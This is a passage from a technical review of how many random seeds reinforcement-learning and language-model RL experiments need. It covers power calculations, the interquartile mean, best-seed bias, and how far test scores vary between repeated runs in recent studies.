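| 1 point | 4 | 6 |
| 2 points | 16 | 17 |
| 5 points | 98 | 100 |

Because $n$ depends on the squares of $\sigma$ and $\Delta$, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs, and halving $\sigma$ cuts the number to a quarter. Evaluation noise is part of $\sigma$, so testing each agent more thoroughly lowers $n$ somewhat. $\sigma$ also depends on the algorithm and the task, so it has to be estimated separately for language-model training.

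The last column is higher because the formula assumes that the researcher knows $\sigma$. In practice the researcher estimates it from the same few runs. If those runs happen to lie close together, the estimated standard error is too small, and an ordinary difference looks large relative to it. The t-test allows for this by raising the threshold, to 2.45 standard errors for four runs per algorithm. A researcher who kept the threshold of 1.96 would get false positives nearly 10% of the time. With the correct threshold, the test detects the 2-point gain only 66% of the time with four runs per algorithm, 79% with five and 88% with six. The correction hardly matters when $n$ is around 100.

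Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, did this kind of calculation with the t distribution for two versions of DDPG, one that explored by adding noise to its actions and one that explored by adding noise to its weights. In five pilot runs of each on Half-Cheetah, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.1$). Colas and colleagues calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size and that ten runs would reduce that chance to 19%. With ten runs, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and $p$ was 0.0037. Their power calculation uses a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs for the same power.

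#### Why a small pilot misleads

The version with noisy weights had a standard deviation of 990 in five runs and 1,454 in ten. Changes of this size are common with so few runs. If scores are normally distributed, a three-run pilot gives an estimate less than half the true standard deviation $\sigma$ 22% of the time ($1 - e^{-1/4}$). The required number of runs is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so more than a fifth of researchers using such a pilot to plan the comparison that needs 98 runs would conclude that fewer than 25 are enough. A pilot can also overestimate $\sigma$. After three runs, a 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

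Five pilot runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the estimate was about 6% too low on average and 40% too low in an unlucky but not extreme case, one standard deviation below the average estimate. For a gain of 0.9 standard deviations, the correct plan was 17 runs, but a researcher with the 40% underestimate would choose 7. That gives slightly less than a one-half chance of detecting the gain. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs per algorithm, and then more runs than the calculation prescribes. This advice is statistically sound, but the pilot alone takes several times as many runs as most papers used for the whole comparison.

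#### How often tests give false positives

Colas and colleagues also compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, DDPG, on Half-Cheetah, and two statistical methods both falsely indicated a difference. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads, gave $p = 0.031$. The bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, which excludes zero.

To find out how often this happens, which a single split of ten runs could not show, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and the bootstrap about 10%. A suitable test therefore keeps the false-positive rate close to its nominal level even with five seeds. Papers that compared averages without a test did not control that rate.

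The bootstrap did worse because five scores represent a distribution poorly. Resampling them understates the variance of their average by a fifth, and the method doesn't account for uncertainty in $\sigma$. For normal data, these two errors would produce a false-positive rate of roughly 12%, close to what Colas and colleagues observed. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's test.

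#### When some runs fail

Formulas based on $\sigma$ work best when scores follow a bell curve, but reinforcement-learning scores often don't. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks with 100 seeds each. SAC is an algorithm that learns from stored moves and rewards varied actions. Only about 32% of the score distributions passed a test for normality at the 5% level. The others were often lopsided or had two peaks.

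On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed. Suppose failed runs score 0 and successful ones score 1. The mean is then 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.46, so "0.70 ± 0.46" gives a range of 0.24 to 1.16. No run scores 0.70, the range leaves out every failure, and its upper end is impossible. A standard error is even less informative about failures, because it shrinks toward zero as the number of runs grows while the share of failed runs stays the same. There is also a 34% chance of seeing no failures in three runs, and a 17% chance in five.

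Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a share of the task's full score range. This makes failures visible without assuming that scores follow a bell curve, but it needs many seeds. A researcher must train 59 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%. Comparing averages can take far fewer runs if the spread is small, so the number needed depends on whether the reader wants to know the typical result or the risk of a bad one.

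### Comparing algorithms on a whole benchmark

Researchers usually compare algorithms on a suite of tasks, and testing each task separately creates many chances for a false positive. With 26 games and a 5% false-positive rate on each, the probability of at least one false positive is 74% if the tests are independent. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance level by the number of tests, but for 26 games this correction roughly doubles the number of runs each game needs. Combining all the games into one score avoids the problem, as long as the combined score is reliable.

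Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits an agent's training to two to three hours of play. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew smaller sets from these runs to see what a paper with 3, 5 or 10 runs might have reported. They scaled scores so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1.

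Papers on this benchmark usually average each game's scores over its runs and report the median across games. That median depends on the one or two games in the middle of the ranking, so it could stay the same even if nearly half the games scored zero. It also varied a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed for medians closer to 50–100 than to the 20 or 30 that experimenters often assume are enough. Small samples also biased the median. The expected median for SPR, the strongest algorithm in this comparison, differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival.

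To test how well the median detects progress, they compared SPR with an imaginary algorithm whose scores were SPR's multiplied by a fixed factor. They report that detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs and detecting a 10% improvement took 100, but also that two sets of 100 runs of SPR itself could differ by 20%. If chance alone can produce a 20% gap, 100 runs probably can't reliably establish a 10% improvement, so that estimate looks optimistic.

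#### Interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the scores from all runs on all tasks after the lowest and highest quarters are discarded. For the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 9.0, the IQM is the average of the middle four, 0.525. The ordinary mean is 1.575, mostly because of the 9.0. If that score were 50, the mean would rise to 6.7 but the IQM would not change. The IQM also varies less from sample to sample than the median, because it uses half of the scores rather than one or two values, so researchers can detect a given improvement with far fewer runs.

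However, the IQM also ignores the worst quarter of runs. If 20% of runs fail on a single task, their scores won't affect it. A method that makes training more reliable without improving its typical result could therefore show no improvement. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, which includes failed runs. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human performance.

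#### Stratified bootstrap

To show the uncertainty of the IQM, they use a stratified bootstrap. It draws $N$ scores with replacement from each game's $N$ runs, so every game contributes the same number of scores. It then computes the IQM of the combined sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm, DER. With ten runs per game, close to the intended 95% of them contained the true value. This is better than the bootstrap coverage Colas and colleagues found on a single task, because 26 games with ten runs each provide 260 scores. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. Pooling games doesn't solve this, because resampling three scores understates the variance within every game by a third. For an ordinary average, a nominal 95%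 interval based on three runs per game would contain the true value about 89% of the time.

#### Performance profiles

A single number can hide that one algorithm is better on easy games and another on hard ones. A performance profile shows the fraction of all runs that score above each level $\tau$:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

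Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the bracket is 1 if that score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. For the eight scores above, the profile is 0.5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.25 at $\tau = 1$. An algorithm whose curve is higher everywhere is better by any sensible summary, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the summary. For example, on the full Atari benchmark, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above every threshold of at least twice human performance, but fewer above lower thresholds.

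#### Which published rankings changed

The clearest reversal was between DER and CURL on Atari 100k. CURL had appeared better, but its published scores, unlike DER's, came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it far exceeded CURL's published result. Their own runs also gave strong evidence that DER is better than CURL, and suggested that it may be better than OTR, another algorithm whose reported score had been higher than DER's.

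Most of the other comparisons changed from "better" to "uncertain". "Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" had claimed a higher median for M-IQN than for Rainbow on the full Atari benchmark, but their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Researchers had also considered C51 much better than the older DQN, but those intervals overlapped heavily too once DQN used a newer optimizer. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat. For Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a random game. UCB-DrAC had been reported to improve on PLR, but the probability that it beats PLR was only 40–50%. For many other claimed improvements, the probability was 50–70%.

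Overlapping intervals don't show that two algorithms are equal. Two 95% intervals of the same width stop overlapping only when the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, an interval for the difference itself is the better check. A probability of improvement near 50% can also hide a real gain, because it ignores the size of the wins. The re-analysis gives good reason to doubt many published rankings, but rarely shows that the opposite ranking is true.

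### Reporting the best seed

If a researcher trains several seeds and reports the highest score, that score rises on average with the number of seeds, even though the algorithm stays the same. For normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 5 points, reporting the best of five seeds adds an average of 5.8 points, nearly three times the 2-point gain that takes 98 runs to detect. Reporting the average of the best two of five still adds 4.1 points.

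Islam and colleagues point out that several public codebases contained routines that search for the best seed. Among the papers Henderson and colleagues list, the original ACKTR paper reports its top two or three runs, and an influential 2016 paper on training many agents in parallel reports its top five.

Comparing algorithms by their best runs favors the less reliable one, even when both get the same number of runs. Suppose two algorithms have the same mean, but one has a spread of 5 points and the other a spread of 1. The best of five runs will on average be 5.8 points above the mean for the first and 1.2 for the second, so the first appears 4.7 points better. Clary and colleagues describe this as a general property of choosing a maximum. It favors whatever varies most, and the bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the length of the test.

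Choosing the best agent is reasonable when a developer needs only one good agent to use. The winning score is still too high, because the winner was probably lucky in its test as well as in its training. Suppose agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of ten then scores 5.5 points above the mean, but only 1.7 points above when tested again. Clary and colleagues recommend fresh test games for the chosen agent. This corrects that agent's score, but another researcher still can't use it to predict the result of training the algorithm again.

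### The cost of more runs

The main objection to these recommendations is that they require too much computation. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000 days. If journals and conferences required that many, only rich laboratories could publish, and researchers would test fewer ideas. Agarwal and colleagues accept that so many runs are infeasible for most projects. They also doubt that faster computers will help, because researchers move on to harder benchmarks as computing power grows.

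One response is to pair the runs. If both algorithms use the same seeds and good luck under one algorithm tends to be good luck under the other, the difference within each pair varies less than the scores do. With a correlation of $r$ between paired scores, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

When runs are paired by seed, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the number needed per algorithm from 98 to 49, but the evidence suggests that sharing seeds alone rarely produces it. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 100 times on Atari 100k, then repeated the training with the same 100 seeds. The correlation between the two sets was quite small, which they attribute to nondeterministic arithmetic on GPUs. Robot-control runs that began from identical weights also diverged. If repeated runs of one algorithm barely correlate, runs of two different algorithms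 probably won't correlate more. With no correlation, pairing makes a difference slightly harder to detect, because a paired t-test with five pairs needs a difference of 2.78 standard errors, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired one. Sharing the test episodes or starting positions is more promising, since it removes noise from the evaluation whether or not the training runs are correlated.

Researchers can also save runs by reusing published ones. Agarwal and colleagues published all the individual scores from their experiments and urge others to do the same. If a comparison needs 25 runs of each algorithm and 100 runs of the baseline are already public, about 14 new runs of the other algorithm, instead of 50 new runs across both, give the same precision. This works only if the new runs use the same code, settings and test protocol as the published ones. The three TRPO implementations show how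 large an error a mismatch could introduce, and more runs would not reveal it.

Henderson and colleagues suggest checking whether more runs are necessary. They raise one algorithm's scores by 25%, resample them many times and count how often the increase is statistically significant. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, but less stable combinations of algorithm and environment needed more. Because the check uses only the few scores already collected, it can miss failures that didn't occur in those runs.

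Researchers can also keep the number of runs small and report an interval. With five runs per algorithm and a spread of 5 points, an observed gain of 2 points has a 95% interval from about −5.3 to 9.3. This result doesn't support a claim of improvement, but others can combine it with later runs. Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests because a test reduces the result to a yes or no, and readers often take "not significant" to mean "no difference". Colas and colleagues, who recommend tests, also stress that a nonsignificant result is not evidence of equality. Reporting an interval instead of a test doesn't change the number of runs needed, since both use the same standard error.

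The remaining option is to make more modest claims. Five runs per algorithm have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two standard deviations, which is 10 points when the standard deviation is 5. That is enough to show that a method makes training succeed where it usually fails, or that it roughly doubles a stable score, and many useful findings are that large. Claiming a 2-point gain under the same conditions requires about 100 runs of each algorithm or a way to reduce the standard deviation.

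## How far test scores differ between repeated runs of language-model reinforcement learning

The measured spread in test scores between language-model runs differs about tenfold between studies. Researchers at Meta found that 32-billion-parameter models trained to write programs had a standard deviation in test accuracy of half a point or less across seeds. The twenty 1.5-billion-parameter models that Feng and colleagues retrained had a standard deviation of nearly 5 points in the share of arithmetic problems solved. By the power calculation for comparing two averages, detecting a 2-point gain takes about three runs per method with the smaller spread and about 90 with the larger.

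### An early reproduction that kept its failed runs

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI experiment that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. The seeds covered every stage after pretraining: fine-tuning on human-written summaries, training a reward model on people's choices between summaries, and PPO against that reward model. The researchers used one learning rate throughout and published the runs that went wrong.

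The reward models' accuracy barely varied between seeds. On held-out preference pairs, they matched the annotators' choices 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the time from the smallest size to the largest, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points.

The policies varied more. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. It chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries nearly 80% of the time, but those from two of the 1-billion-parameter runs less than 20% of the time. Those two policies had moved far from their starting point, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and produced summaries without spaces between words. They had also earned more reward in training than the other runs, so a researcher judging by reward alone would have picked them as the best.

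The seed may not be the only cause of the two failed runs. At this size, the reward models matched GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% at the larger sizes. A poor reward model could have made failure likely, with chance determining which runs failed. Either way, a researcher who left out the two failures would report a much smaller spread.

### Repeated runs from one starting model

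More recent studies usually repeat only the reinforcement learning, starting every run from the same fine-tuned model. Li Chen and colleagues ran GRPO three times from one checkpoint of their 2-billion-parameter screen-clicking model. The three resulting models differed by at most 0.9 points on 2,000 held-out examples from the training source, 0.6 points on 1,530 screenshots of professional software, and 0.4 points (two tasks) on 510 operating-system tasks.

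Scores on those 510 tasks moved much more within a single run. In one configuration that began reinforcement learning later, the score started at 49.2%, rose to 52.4% after 100 steps and fell to 47.5% by step 1,000. Li Chen and colleagues report each configuration's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on the outside benchmarks. If they chose each seed's checkpoint this way, the small ranges describe runs near their peaks, and the final scores may differ more.

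*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined rewards for competitive programming. A program earned the reward if it passed every test up to a certain input size, so a low limit also rewarded slow programs. Zheng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters under three such limits, with three seeds for each combination of model size and limit. After 6,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter models scored 61.7% under the loosest reward and 61.6% under the strictest, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 points. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

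These scores must come from the full benchmark, although one caption attributes them to its hard problems alone. Under the strictest reward, the large models failed 57.7% of their attempts on hard problems, so at most 42.3% were correct, too few to produce these scores.

| Study | Parameters | Stages with new seeds | Runs | Test | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, reward models | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | Fine-tuning and reward model | 4 per size | Held-out preference pairs | SD 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points |
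| Huang and colleagues, policies | 1 billion | Fine-tuning, reward model and PPO | 4 | Win rate against human summaries | Two runs below 20% |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 20 | 480 attempts per model | 34% to 49%; SD nearly 5 points |
| Li Chen and colleagues | 2 billion | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 2,000, 1,530 and 510 examples | Ranges of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points |
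| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 3 for each of 3 rewards | Programming problems, 10 answers each | SD 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 3 for each of 3 rewards | The same | SD up to 0.5 points |

The range of three draws from a normal distribution averages 1.7 standard deviations (SDs), so Li Chen and colleagues' ranges correspond to SDs of roughly 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 points.

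Zheng and colleagues take the smaller spread at 32 billion parameters as a sign that larger models are less sensitive to the seed, but their evidence is suggestive at best. Pooling the three rewards gives only six degrees of freedom at each size. If the pooled standard deviation is 0.5 points for the large models and 0.85 for the small ones, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.3 to 1.1 and from 0.5 to 1.9 respectively. The two sizes also came from different model families with different fine-tuning data, so the smaller spread may not be due to size.

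Overall accuracy can also vary less between runs than its components do. On the hard problems, 49.0% of the large models' programs crashed or gave a wrong answer under the strictest reward, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

### How much of the spread comes from testing

Scores also vary when the same trained model is tested repeatedly. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine published models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling the answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions worth 3.3 percentage points each, scores varied by up to 15 points. On AMC 2023, which has 40 questions worth 2.5 points each, they varied by up to 13.

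The paper's text describes these variations as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too large. If a model's answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of a 30-question score is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance of solving each question. The 15 points are more plausibly the gap between the best and worst of 20 tests. For a normal distribution, that gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be about 4 points, still several times the spread between the retrained models of Li Chen and colleagues or Zheng and colleagues.

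Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten tests, which would reduce a standard deviation of 4 points to 1.3. The papers they surveyed used 1 to 64 answers per question. The same model's score on AIME 2024 also changed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, moved some scores by up to 15 points. A difference between two papers' published scores can therefore come entirely from their test settings.

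Repeating a test doesn't remove the luck in which questions it contains. Suppose a model averages 30% on questions of a certain kind. Its score on a test of 30 random questions then has a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If the sampling of answers accounts for 4 points of this, the choice of questions accounts for about 7.4 (the variances add, and $8.4^2 - 4^2 \approx 7.4^2$). Two models tested on the same questions share some of this luck, so comparing their scores is more reliable than predicting either's score on next year's competition.

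#### Deterministic tests

Always choosing the most probable token removes random variation in a model's answers, but the number of questions still affects the spread between seeds, because two equally good models can solve different questions. Suppose two such models disagree on 10% of a test and each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model. On 500 questions, they disagree on 50, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ questions, or 1.4 percentage points. On 30 questions, they disagree on 3, and the standard deviation is 1.7 questions, or 5.8 percentage points. The effect of the seed therefore appears about four times as large on the shorter test, even though the models are the same.

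Huang and colleagues' reward models show the same pattern, even though a reward model gives a fixed score and involves no sampling. The standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.4 points across the whole validation set, but it reached 3.1 points on individual batches of that set and 13.9 points on one subset of news article summaries. A spread is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the test. The scores of Li Chen and colleagues' three models spanned a range of only two tasks out of 510, either because the models solved nearly the same tasks or because their gains and losses happened to cancel out.

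#### Separating the two sources

In Feng and colleagues' experiment, with 480 attempts and a success rate of about 40%, test noise has a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points. Subtracting its variance from that of the observed 5-point spread leaves a standard deviation of about 4 points from training, so most of the spread reflects real differences between runs.

For the 32-billion-parameter programming models, differences in training may add almost nothing detectable to the spread in scores between runs. Zheng and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem. If the full benchmark has two to three times as many problems as the 123 hard ones, sampling noise would be around 0.6 points (assuming that half of the variance in results comes from some problems being easier than others). That is at least as large as the observed spread of 0.2 to 0.5 points. Testing one checkpoint several times,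 as Li Chen and colleagues did, would show how much of the spread comes from training. Sampling noise explains less of the variation in failure types on the hard problems. With 1,230 answers per model, it could account for at most 1.4 of the 3.3 points.

Noise affects claims about individual problems more than claims about average scores, because errors on different problems tend to cancel out in an average. This may explain why, in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, resampling a fixed model reproduced most of the disagreement between seeds.

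Error bars often cover only part of the uncertainty in a test score. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 sources of training tasks for an 8-billion-parameter agent. For each source, they fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples and tested it on three benchmarks of 100, 100 and 89 tasks, with three attempts per task. The best score on the first benchmark, which tests software repair, was 32.3%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the 300 attempts were independent draws from a large pool of tasks, the standard error would be 2.7 points. The reported 1.8 is consistent with a calculation that treats the 100 tasks as fixed and counts only the variation between attempts. That calculation omits variation from the choice of tasks and from the training seed.

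Variation between runs hardly matters when the differences between sources are large. The lowest-ranked source, for example, scored zero on the same benchmark. But when Raoof and colleagues mixed sources, the best four averaged 18.2% across the benchmarks and the best two averaged 18.1%. Noise between attempts alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.9 points, so retraining could easily reverse the order of the two mixes.

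### Published gains close to the spread

When each method is run only once, a small gain can be due to chance even if scores vary little between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, two single runs differ by more than $2.8\sigma$ about 5% of the time by chance, so a gain of 1.4 points is significant at the 5% level only if $\sigma$ is at most half a point.

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples of using tools to answer questions about images, then applied the same GRPO training to each version. With the full set of long tool-use examples, the final model answered 66.2% of 6,431 questions correctly. With a subset chosen because the examples contained more reasoning before each tool call, it answered 69.8% correctly. A random subset with a similar mix of examples gave 68.4%.

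If the spread between seeds was 0.7 to 1.0 points, as in Zheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the 3.5-point gain over the full set would be significant but the 1.4-point gain over the random subset would not. The comparison with the random subset matters more for the paper's argument because it separates the effect of reasoning before each call from the effect of a different mix of examples. This is only a rough check, since Zheng and colleagues measured the spread on programming tasks and it may differ for image questions. Hu and colleagues also have separate evidence that the reasoning helps. When they shortened it in otherwise identical examples, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks and by 2.1 points overall.

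Repeating only the new method doesn't reduce the noise in the scores it is compared with. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and reached an average of 42.8% on seven benchmarks. They consider this statistically equal to the 43.0% of a rival that learned from a much larger model, and claim gains of 1.4 and 2.3 points over two others. Where the test protocols matched, they took the rivals' scores from the original papers. If a rival's score comes from a single run, the standard error of the difference can't fall below $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs, however many times they repeat their own method. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, a gain of 1.4 points is at most 1.4 standard errors.

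The average also gives each benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, contributes 0.8 of the 2.3 points because the new method scored 5.8 points higher on it. At 40% accuracy, a single score on 125 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 points from the choice of questions and the sampling of answers.

Li Chen and colleagues state that, on every benchmark they report, the spread across their repeated runs is smaller than the gap between their best configuration and every alternative that started reinforcement learning late or skipped it. This is true on the two outside benchmarks with repeated runs, where the gaps are at least 1.0 and 2.9 points, but not on the held-out examples from the training source. The best configuration scored 76.5% on those examples, the same as one of the models without any reinforcement learning. They also repeated only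 the best configuration, so the comparison assumes that the others vary as little.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many reported gains from reinforcement learning disappeared when they tested the models under uniform conditions. Further reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to models already trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Gains were larger for models that started without such training. In one figure, the improvements from several methods fall within the range over which the starting model's score varied by chance. This overlap is a good reason to distrust a single test, but it doesn't show that the improvements are zero. For example, if single tests have a standard deviation of 4 points and their scores span 15 points, averaging 20 tests of each model can still reliably detect a 5-point gain. The paper's significance tests on average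 scores are stronger evidence, but they apply to the published checkpoints, and retraining could still give better or worse models.

### Whether reinforcement learning varies more than supervised fine-tuning

The measured spreads don't show that reinforcement learning scores generally vary more than those of supervised fine-tuning, as one might expect because reinforcement learning generates its own training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three supervised fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy. For three runs, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is close to the figure for Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning and far above those of Li Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, and part of the 7.7 points is test noise.

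Reinforcement learning can reduce differences in accuracy. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on three datasets, whose examples contained one tool call, two or three calls, or at least four. Before reinforcement learning, the three resulting models answered 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% of the questions correctly when they had access to tools. Afterwards they answered 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2% correctly, so the range shrank from 16 points to 1.4. Most of the initial gap came from poor tool use, since the range without tools was only 3.9 points before reinforcement learning and 2.9 after. These differences came from the data rather than the seed, but reinforcement learning could also shrink differences between seeds, because a run with lower accuracy has more failures to learn from.

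Hu and colleagues also give an idealized equation for this process. For a single question with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy $A$ changes as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A(1-A)$$

where $t$ measures the amount of training. Accuracy rises fastest at 50%, where the model has both successes and failures to compare. Subtracting the equations for two runs gives the change in the gap between them:

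$$\frac{d(A_1 - A_2)}{dt} = (A_1 - A_2)(1 - A_1 - A_2)$$

The gap between two runs shrinks if their accuracies add up to more than 100% and grows if they add up to less. For example, runs at 10% and 20% move further apart at first, while runs at 70% and 80% converge. This would fit the large spread among Feng and colleagues' models, which solved fewer than half of their problems, and the small spread among Zheng and colleagues' large models, which solved over 60%. But the equation leaves out the random sampling that makes runs differ, and the two studies differ in many other ways, so the match may be a coincidence.

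The design of most repeated-run studies also favors reinforcement learning. Li Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues started all seeds from a fine-tuned model that could already do the task, so their spreads exclude any variation from that earlier stage. A fair comparison would start reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning from the same model, with the same number of seeds and the same test. It would also count failed runs separately, because Huang and colleagues' two broken policies suggest that the two methods may differ more in how often a run goes badly wrong than in how much the successful runs vary.

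### Which runs researchers repeat

Most of the experiments with repeated runs used three or four seeds and models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. As in simulated control, so few runs can easily miss occasional failures. Even Feng and colleagues' twenty runs would have a 12% chance of missing a failure that affects one run in ten. The small spreads are therefore better evidence about typical runs than about the risk of a bad one.

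All runs of a given size in each study also started from the same pretrained model. The results therefore leave out variation from the pretraining seed, which affects developers who train a new model from scratch but not those who use the same public model. Training settings may matter too. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00000014, about a twentieth of the rate in Huang and colleagues' PPO runs, and strictly limited the size of each update. Smaller steps would probably keep runs closer together, although neither study tested this.

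Authors often repeat runs to show that their result is reliable. Li Chen and colleagues call their headline numbers effectively reproducible on the basis of three seeds, and Zheng and colleagues use repeated runs to rule out chance as an explanation for their main finding. Both uses are legitimate, but a team whose gain disappeared under new seeds would have less reason to publish, so published spreads may be too small on average. Feng and colleagues found the largest standard deviation in the table, and they also found large differences between seeds in how often models admit failure.

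The computing time required limits the evidence at larger scales. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs occupied 256 processors for about 44 hours, or about 11,000 processor-hours. These are the largest repeated runs in the table, but they are research experiments, not the training of a leading commercial model. Commercial training may combine many tasks and use learned reward models alongside programs that check answers, and each could change the spread in scores. Results from two model sizes with overlapping confidence intervals are not enough to predict whether the spread would be larger or smaller in commercial training.

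## When the seed decides which behavior the model learns

A standard deviation describes repeated runs well when they scatter around one typical result. It can mislead when some runs learn one behavior and the rest learn another. Suppose a researcher trains two methods six times each and gets these invented scores:

| Method | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19, 35, 46, 54, 65, 81 | 50 | 21.9 |
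| B | 29, 30, 31, 69, 70, 71 | 50 | 21.9 |

A paper would report both methods as 50 ± 22. A guess of 50 is sensible for method A's next run but will probably be wrong by about 20 points for method B, whose runs end near 30 or near 70. A better summary of method B gives the two typical scores and the share of runs at each. That share is hard to estimate from few runs. If half of all runs reach each outcome, three runs will all reach the same one 25% of the time, and the researcher will then report a standard deviation of about 1 point.

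Results can vary widely without falling into separate groups. Feng and colleagues' twenty retrained models admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If half the models had admitted 26% and the other half 90%, the standard deviation would have been about 33 points. Twenty draws from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 19 points would typically span about 71 points, close to the 64 observed. The results therefore look more like one wide distribution, although two broad, overlapping groups could also fit.

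### Equal training reward, unequal test results

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Starting from a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy from about 2% to about 18% with one seed but barely raised it with another. The probability of getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts also rose substantially with the first seed, but fell with the second.

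The training reward curves were nearly identical for the two seeds, so they didn't show that one run was failing. The difference appeared midway through training in the reward on held-out problems, which never rose above 10% in the unsuccessful run. That 10% came entirely from the reward for format. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1, so a model that always used the format but never solved a problem would average 0.1.

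GRPO can reinforce the format as strongly as a correct answer. Suppose all 32 responses to a problem are wrong, but 8 use the format and earn 0.1 each, while the other 24 earn nothing. The average reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.043, so each formatted response gets an advantage of 1.73. If those 8 were correct instead and the other 24 still earned nothing, each correct response would get the same advantage. Once all 32 responses are formatted but wrong, the problem stops contributing to the update until the model produces a correct answer. A single correct answer among the 32 would get an advantage of 5.6.

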